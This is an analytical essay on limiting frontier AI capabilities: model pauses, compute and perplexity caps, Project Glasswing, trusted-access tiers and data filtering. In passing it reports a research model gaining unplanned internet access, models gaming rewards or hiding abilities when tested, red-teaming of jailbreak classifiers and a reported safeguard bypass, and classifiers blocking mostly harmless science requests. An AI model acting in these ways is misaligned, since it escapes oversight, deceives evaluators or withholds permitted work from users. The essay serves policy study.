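The best evidence against the economic argument is OpenAI's decision in late September 2026 not to release a new model after it performed poorly in safety evaluations. Reuters, in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026), identifies the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of OpenAI's standards for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

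OpenAI had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, as it explained in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026).

A company that only maximised short-term profit would probably not have paused, or shelved the successor to GPT-6 Astra. But the pause lasted eleven days, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale when it shelved the successor. OpenAI withheld that model because it did not trust the model's behaviour. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was no less capable and solved AISI's hardest hacking range. This is evidence that developers will give up some profit to delay a model, but not that they will keep a skill out of their products.

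InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed training its next flagship model by six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve the company's security and controls. The company transferred more than 100 specialists to safety work and fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its infrastructure. It also introduced a 14-day cooling-off period after training, during which it will not use a new model to speed up further development.

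Amodei asked the US government to make similar rules compulsory, with pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models. That is four to six times as long as Anthropic's self-imposed cooling-off period, though the two rules are not identical. The difference is a rough measure of how much more restraint Anthropic thinks it could accept if its rivals were bound by the same rules.

Only Moonshot has reduced a model's skill. It removed hacking material from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and accepted a lower score on its hacking test. The Indian Express reports that the stated reason was "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model can't be withdrawn once its weights are public, so the company had to act before release.

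Moonshot may also have been preparing for regulation. A week before the announcement, China published draft export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. The draft is still open for comment, and Moonshot must have made its decision about training well before it appeared, though the company could have anticipated the rules. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much of the decision came from ethical concerns and how much from preparing for regulation. The difference matters a great deal for predicting other developers' behaviour, because regulation can apply to every company in a country, including those that don't share Moonshot's ethical concerns.

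The limit also cost fairly little revenue, because Moonshot kept the general coding skill that customers pay for. And its promise is relative to the best closed models. If those become better at hacking next year, Moonshot can release a model as good as today's best and still keep its word.

### Would rivals slow down if they trusted each other?

In an essay on restraining AI capabilities, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, says he thinks people are too quick to call the race between developers a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, two countries might rush to build superintelligence. One country estimates a 50% chance of human extinction if it gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

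The best choice then depends on how you value the worlds in which people survive. For example, you might assign 100 to a world led by your own country, 40 to one led by the rival, 70 (halfway between those two) to the outcome when neither rushes, and 0 to extinction.

- If the rival goes slowly, going slowly too is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63, and rushing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50.
- If the rival rushes, going slowly is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16. Rushing as well, with an even chance of finishing first, is worth 33.

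The best choice is therefore to copy the rival, as it is for companies A and B when lifting the limit costs between 3 and 4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma because neither side gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps.

The hope depends on the values and probabilities assumed. If you valued a world led by the rival at 0, no better than extinction, the slow outcome would be worth 45 and rushing alone 50, and the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. With these probabilities, that is true whenever you value the rival's world below about 11. Carlsmith points out that a player may also have false beliefs. A government that thinks the chance of extinction is negligible will rush whatever anyone else does.

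He distinguishes restraint by one developer from restraint by several. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead" by using its advantage for safety work, but only until the lead runs out. In hacking, leads have lasted from a few weeks to several months. A developer can also drop out of the race, but the remaining developers will go on creating the same risks.

This is why Carlsmith wants collective restraint, or at least preparations for it, which he calls building the brakes. He thinks regulation within one country is more likely to work than agreements between countries, though he is fairly pessimistic even about that. A government could make AI developers prove that their systems are safe, as governments already do with airlines and nuclear power stations. Agreements between countries are harder because no higher authority can enforce them. He also worries that international restraint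 could concentrate power in whoever runs it, give authoritarian states an advantage, or let unused progress build up and take effect all at once when the restraint ends. He still favours trying because, he argues, anyone who rejects restraint in every case has no plan for cases where survival requires it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in "What's In A Name?" (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.

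"Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the White House set two deadlines that month. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

None of these commitments stops a company from building or selling any capability. They could help if the companies are in a stag hunt, because an auditor could reassure A that B has kept its limit. They would do little in a prisoner's dilemma, where A wants to lift its limit even if A is sure that B won't. The six companies are all American, so the accord provides no assurance about Moonshot or Z.ai.

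In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as hoping that companies will agree on common limits. Altman also thinks that discussing how to measure those limits would serve the accord's goals.

### Capping computing power

A stronger agreement would limit the computing power used to train and run a model. In *Close the Gates*, the physicist Aguirre (2024) proposes indefinite hard limits on the total operations used to train a neural network and on how fast the finished network runs. He estimates that training a model like GPT-4 took about 10^25 operations, and that a model needs about 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second to process text as fast as a person does.

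He argues that AI systems better than human experts at nearly everything may be only a few years away. In his view, they would disrupt society faster than anyone could manage, and they could improve themselves until people lost control of them. He argues that weaker systems can deliver nearly all the benefits people want, and that good governance could contain their risks. He considers a limit feasible because people have held back from other technologies, such as human cloning and advanced biological weapons.

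The re-derivation argument applies only weakly to a compute cap. A data filter leaves the model's reasoning intact, so the model can use it to work out what is missing, whereas a compute cap limits the reasoning itself. In the earlier example of ten missing steps, a cap would lower the model's chance of guessing each one. A speed limit would also reduce the number of guesses a system can make in a week, although its owner could get around this by running more copies.

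Unlike a narrow filter, the cap makes the model worse at everything. Company A would therefore give up much more profit than it would by leaving out virology, and would be more tempted to cheat. The profit at stake also makes Aguirre's historical examples less encouraging. Cloning people was never a large industry, while Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Aguirre does have one practical advantage, which Carlsmith also mentions. Advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers, so governments can count the chips.

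### What better algorithms do to a cap

Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a fixed cap on computing allows stronger models every year. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In 2024, Aguirre described systems trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations as current. If governments had imposed a cap of 10^26 operations then, it would have allowed most of the 2026 Claude models.

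METR's work at Anthropic offers similar evidence. According to Chan and Huamani, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the company's faster progress, and guessed that the main cause was AI's help with the research.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls Kaplan's figure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres. Some of these plans assume that governments can watch every cluster of computers big enough to train a dangerous model. If much smaller clusters are enough, they may already miss some. Another user of the site, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, such as Claude Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 operations. That is a fair correction, but at the usual pace of improvement it buys only a year or two.

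Supporters of caps can reply that a government can lower them. Anthropic has recommended lowering a threshold that determines which models the rules apply to. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic accepted 10^26 operations as a starting point when it supported a California law that regulates large models, but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks it trains more efficiently. Lowering this threshold is much easier than lowering a cap would be, because the threshold does not forbid anything.

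"A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. The table shows how quickly, at that rate of improvement, a cap of 10^26 operations would have to fall to hold ability constant. The last column assumes chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second, about as many as a leading AI chip from 2023.

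| Years from now | Cap, in training operations | Chips needed to reach the cap in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | About 7,900 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | About 1,300 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 220 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | About 37 |

An inspector can find a building with 7,900 of these chips, but would have almost no hope of finding 37 among all the chips that companies and universities use for other things. So even if governments kept lowering a cap, after a few years they could no longer enforce it. Each reduction would also outlaw training runs that were legal the year before, and the companies that depend on those runs would fight it.

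The table may be too pessimistic, because its figures are based on algorithms improving as fast under a cap as without one. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cap that covered experiments as well as finished models would probably slow the improvements that make it less effective. Nobody knows by how much, and AI systems could speed up those improvements again by doing more of the research.

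### Limiting what models can do, however they were trained

One way around the problem is to cap a result of training instead of the computing that goes into it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word or piece of a word in text it has not seen. A developer that found a better algorithm would get a lower perplexity and reach the limit sooner, so nobody would need to update the rule.

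OpenAI reports the logarithm of this measure. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has seen transformative skills in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. Developers would promise not to cross a given score until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. OpenAI decided to publish its scores even though they show competitors how far along it is.

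Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's proposed AI speed limit but doubted its measure, perplexity, which describes a model after pre-training and misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used, which compare OpenAI's models on perplexity and on an index of overall ability.

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Ability index (higher is better) |
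|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. It could also have pushed developers towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue aims its developers never intended.

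He would combine several measures: tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, auditors based inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder to write into a treaty, and a model that suspects it is being tested could still hide its abilities. Of these measures, the use of auditors has progressed furthest. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic has committed to admitting outside evaluators and that OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of them too.

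## What can a limit achieve if it will not last?

A capability limit that lasts only a few months can still prevent harm if people use those months to prepare. If a hospital repairs its computers while only trusted companies have an AI model that can break into them, the hospital will be safer once criminals have such a model too. Anthropic tried roughly this with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Its partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in the first weeks, but fixing flaws was much slower than finding them.

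### Buying time to adapt

In 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner argued for temporary limits in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner shared their worry but doubted that these measures could work for more than a couple of years. The best model costs more to train each year, but matching any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A capability that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

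A government can track the most advanced systems by watching a few enormous computing clusters. But to stop a fixed skill from spreading, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with the enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

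Toner suggests treating the delay before a skill spreads as an adaptation buffer, a limited time when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The buffer can be longer than the catch-up time because it starts when people can clearly forecast a skill, which may be before any model has it. Better forecasts start the buffer earlier, and holding back open-weight models extends it.

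Many of the preparations don't involve AI. For cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring outbreaks. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in either field. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued for reducing the harm a given capability does once it has spread. They thought controlling which systems get built and who gets them would become less feasible as the number of developers grew.

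Toner limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that a buffer would help against an AI system with bad aims of its own, because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none adapting to machines more capable than they are. She also concedes that buffers may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once. A buffer could end without a new model if someone invents a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking.

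### What a delay is worth

Suppose that a million computer systems have a weakness that only a restricted model can exploit, and that defenders fix 20% of the remaining weak systems each month. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months in hacking. About 410,000 systems would still be exposed after four months and 210,000 after seven, so the three extra months would roughly halve the number.

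| Share of remaining systems fixed each month | Still exposed after 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 70% | 54% |
| 20% | 41% | 21% | 7% |
| 40% | 13% | 3% | 0.2% |

In this example, the speed of repairs matters more than the length of the delay. Defenders who fix 40% of the remaining exposed systems each month have fewer left after four months than defenders who fix 20% have after seven. At 5% a month, more than half of the systems are still exposed after a year. An early warning also helps, because defenders can find staff and money before the delay begins. If defenders who fix 20% a month spend the first two months of the delay on that, 64% of the systems are still exposed after four months instead of 41%.

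Real repairs would probably slow down, because people fix the easy systems first and can't fix some old equipment at all. If a tenth of the systems can't be fixed, 47% are still exposed after four months and 29% after seven.

Reducing the number of exposed systems also may not reduce the number of attacks. A gang with the staff to attack only 1,000 systems a year will find enough targets among 210,000 as easily as among 410,000. Against that gang, the delay helps mainly if defenders use it to fix the systems where an attack would do the most damage.

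### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose its first partners with this in mind. When it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model to more than 40 organisations through Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. A flaw in Apple's or Microsoft's software exposes many people, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

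Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 weaknesses in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read these projects' code, and often only volunteers maintain it. The table shows that few of the serious flaws had gone through the whole process by late May.

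| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and this serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Nobody had checked 175 of the 530 reports. Anthropic sent those because the maintainers preferred to get them directly. If the unchecked flaws are real and serious as often as the checked ones, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched about 2%.

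That figure makes progress look somewhat worse than it was. Maintainers usually have 90 days to respond before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Anthropic also thinks it failed to count some patches. But several maintainers said they had no capacity left, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Companies that could fix their own code moved faster, patching over 2,100 weaknesses in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could pay to use. In either case, a patch protects only the users who install it.

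In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the project. They were in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

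A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, available to everyone, with safeguards it now considered strong enough. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months, so they may have been almost finished on 2 June. But neither announcement mentioned a test that the safeguards had previously failed and now passed.

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the version for vetted defenders. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials believed they knew of a bypass, apparently of the model's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored worldwide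 access to Fable 5 at the end of June, after the government relaxed the order. Mythos 5 became available again to a set of US organisations. Defenders still had the older Mythos Preview because the order did not cover it.

The full restriction therefore lasted nine weeks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had roughly matched Mythos Preview after about three. It is hard to tell how many attacks the delay prevented, since attackers might never have found some of the 10,000 flaws. But the work was clearly unfinished. On 27 August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that nearly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, came out around the same time.

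### Weaknesses that two companies kept secret

A software company can patch a browser in days, but replacing the mathematics that protects internet traffic takes years. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of that mathematics while testing unreleased models. They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them and tightened security around their most capable models. Both were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

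The attacks Anthropic published in July, on HAWK and the simplified version of AES, affected no system in use. On 30 November it also published papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers, after outside cryptographers had seen drafts. The withheld weaknesses are separate and affect systems people rely on now.

The US government's post-quantum standards already provide a replacement that the weaknesses do not affect. They use different mathematics and resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching to these standards several years from now but will instead finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner, which gives them just under seven months. The US government has longer. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline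 for federal systems from 2035 to 2030, and that new purchases for national security systems must meet the stricter requirement from 1 January 2027.

The secret may not last that long. Two companies have already found weaknesses separately, so a third could too, although few others have such capable models. The announcement also makes the search easier, because rivals now know that the weaknesses exist, that AI can find them and that the post-quantum standards don't share them. According to the timeline in Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256, a widely used encryption standard. That may have revealed a little more, though their reasons need not involve the secret findings.

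But if the companies had said nothing, other organisations would have had less reason to hurry. They had to reveal enough to persuade people to switch without revealing how to mount an attack.

The switch to a new encryption standard will come too late for some data. The National Security Agency (NSA), which advises the US government on encryption, warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read when they become able to decrypt it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* also quotes the US authorities as saying that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, because a medical record copied this year may still be sensitive in ten years, and no new standard can protect that copy.

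The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports being careful about disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing down research into such weaknesses. She argues that encryption has become strong because people keep attacking it in the open, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her to defend their testing. None of them is neutral, since Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and the two AI companies want to continue their research.

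The argument is convincing for encryption, where a replacement was ready and rivals could plausibly make the same discovery. It would be weaker for a method of making a virus more dangerous, because defenders might need years to develop a vaccine. Research results can also be stolen. CBS News points out that hackers might steal new methods of breaking encryption from the laboratories that discover them.

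The secrecy also had a downside. For days before the lattice papers came out, people speculated that AI had broken the encryption everyone uses. Elliot Glazer, whom Zvi quotes, blamed Anthropic and others who had kept the papers secret for causing unnecessary panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, put more of the blame on commentators who did not wait for the facts. When the papers turned out to pose no practical danger, some people concluded that there had been nothing to worry about. Zvi notes that they were wrong, because the companies had more serious findings they had not published.

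### One model with two levels of access

A developer that restricts a whole model also withholds its harmless skills. Trusted access, which lifts some safeguards for vetted users, avoids much of this loss. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry. When they detect one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. The same happens when someone seems to be collecting answers to train a competing model. Vetted defenders got Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards, and Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

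This is control rather than a capability limit, because Fable's weights contain every skill Mythos has. Someone who stole them would have the full model. GRAM, which puts a subject in a removable module, could take the skill out of the public version, but Anthropic has not used it in Claude.

A lot depends on the classifiers. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack them, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, a single method that gets harmful requests in general past the classifiers. AISI made some progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch attackers before they do much. To help catch them, it keeps business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days.

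The arrangement has since become more flexible. In November 2026, Anthropic again offered one model in two versions, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* adds that security teams can also apply to use advanced hacking skills on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When OpenAI announced its Astra model, it similarly reserved the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

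Each new organisation in such a programme gives more defenders access to the model, but also adds employees who could misuse it or lose their passwords. A developer that keeps expanding its programme gradually ends the restriction, which may be what it wants if defenders are preparing at about the same pace.

### What temporary limits cost

After the June expansion, about 200 organisations were in Project Glasswing or about to join. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 100,000, the programme would have reached about 0.2% of them. A small water company outside the programme might benefit from its suppliers' repairs, but it couldn't use the model to check its own network.

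The limits also hindered scientists. At its launch, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but dangerous sessions are presumably much rarer. If the rate was 5% and one session in 1,000 was dangerous, at least 98% of the sessions that triggered the safeguards were harmless. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer unnecessary blocks than the version before it, so developers can reduce such blocks over time.

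A limit can also make people feel safer than they are. Anthropic's June forecast may still prove right for "many" companies, but a defender who read it as a promise of six safe months would have been unprepared for GLM-5.3 in August. A long delay can be worse than a short one if it makes defenders complacent. In the patching example, fixing 5% of the remaining systems each month for seven months leaves 70% exposed, while fixing 20% each month for four months leaves 41%.

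When a limit holds a skill back and then fails, attackers may get a much more advanced version all at once. Defenders will have had more time but less practice, since they will have missed the small attacks that reveal weak points and persuade people to spend money on repairs when a skill spreads gradually. Anthropic softened the jump by widening access in stages and keeping classifiers on the public version. Nobody can release open weights this way, because anyone can download the full model on the first day.

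### Is a filter redundant?

Some critics think temporary limits based on data filtering are hardly worth having. Suppose a filter works perfectly, and the model knows nothing about dangerous viruses, loses no other ability and resists attempts to fine-tune the knowledge back in. With a search engine, the model could still look up the missing facts and reason from them. To prevent this, the developer must either train the model not to research the subject or monitor it and block such research. If those safeguards work, the critics say, they would also stop a model that already knew the facts, so the filter adds nothing.

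The logic is sound, but it requires safeguards that almost never fail. In its description of Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic acknowledges that they might fail. If safeguards sometimes fail, a filter can still help, provided it stops some of the attempts they miss. Suppose a filter and a monitor each stop 90% of harmful attempts. If their failures are independent, only 1% of attempts get past both. If they fail on the same attempts, 10% get past both, and the filter is redundant.

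Losing one layer probably weakens the other without removing it. Someone who has got past the monitor can usually tell the model to search the web, but the search takes time, some of the material may be hard to find, and each query gives the developer another chance to notice. O'Brien and colleagues tested a combination of defences by adding circuit breaking to their filtered models. Circuit breaking is training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful material. It helped when an attacker put the missing biology in the prompt, which filtering alone could not handle. But none of their defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing biology.

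The critics are therefore mostly right about closed models with search tools and good monitoring, and Wei's account of Anthropic's experience also suggests this. A narrow filter may still be worth having as insurance.

Defenders of filtering care more about open-weight models, where filtering is more valuable because a gap in the model's knowledge may be the only safeguard left. Filtering is the best safeguard available for these models, but it is temporary because search tools and cheap retraining can fill the gap.

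### Running a temporary limit responsibly

A developer that relies on a temporary limit should state at the start what result would show the limit has ended. Otherwise it will have to decide while under pressure to release something. Anthropic said in advance that Mythos-level skills would become public once it had strong enough safeguards, but it did not publish a score or test for deciding when that was. For a filter, the developer could state that the limit will count as ended once the model, after fine-tuning and with a search engine, completes a certain share of the steps in a harmless stand-in task.

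One such test isn't enough, because the limit can also end when another developer releases a model without it. The developer that set the limit should therefore run the same test on competitors' best models, including every major open-weight release. It can also lift the limit itself, so it should promise to announce any change in advance, ideally with an outside auditor to confirm that the limit is still in place.

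Tests should also be frequent. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking exercise a model can solve doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it could grow almost sixfold between yearly tests, compared with about 56% between tests three months apart.

A developer can use the same trend to estimate when to start work on the replacement safeguard. Suppose a limit stops being safe when models can solve exercises that take an expert eight hours, and a replacement takes six months to build and check. The length of exercise that models can solve would grow about 2.4-fold in those six months, so work must start when it reaches about 3.3 hours. If the latest test might be three months old, work must start when that test shows about 2.1 hours. Models have recently improved faster than this trend, so a careful developer would start even earlier.

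Outsiders need enough time to attack the replacement before the limit ends. AISI had only a short initial period with Fable 5, and the government's order came three days after release. Because Anthropic had kept the weights private, it could switch the model off and restore it later.

A developer that publishes weights can't do that, so any lasting replacement must be outside the model, in patched software or in companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. These take longer to put in place than a classifier and depend on people the developer doesn't control. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. At a repair rate of 20% a month, defenders could have fixed about 11% of the still-exposed systems in that time.
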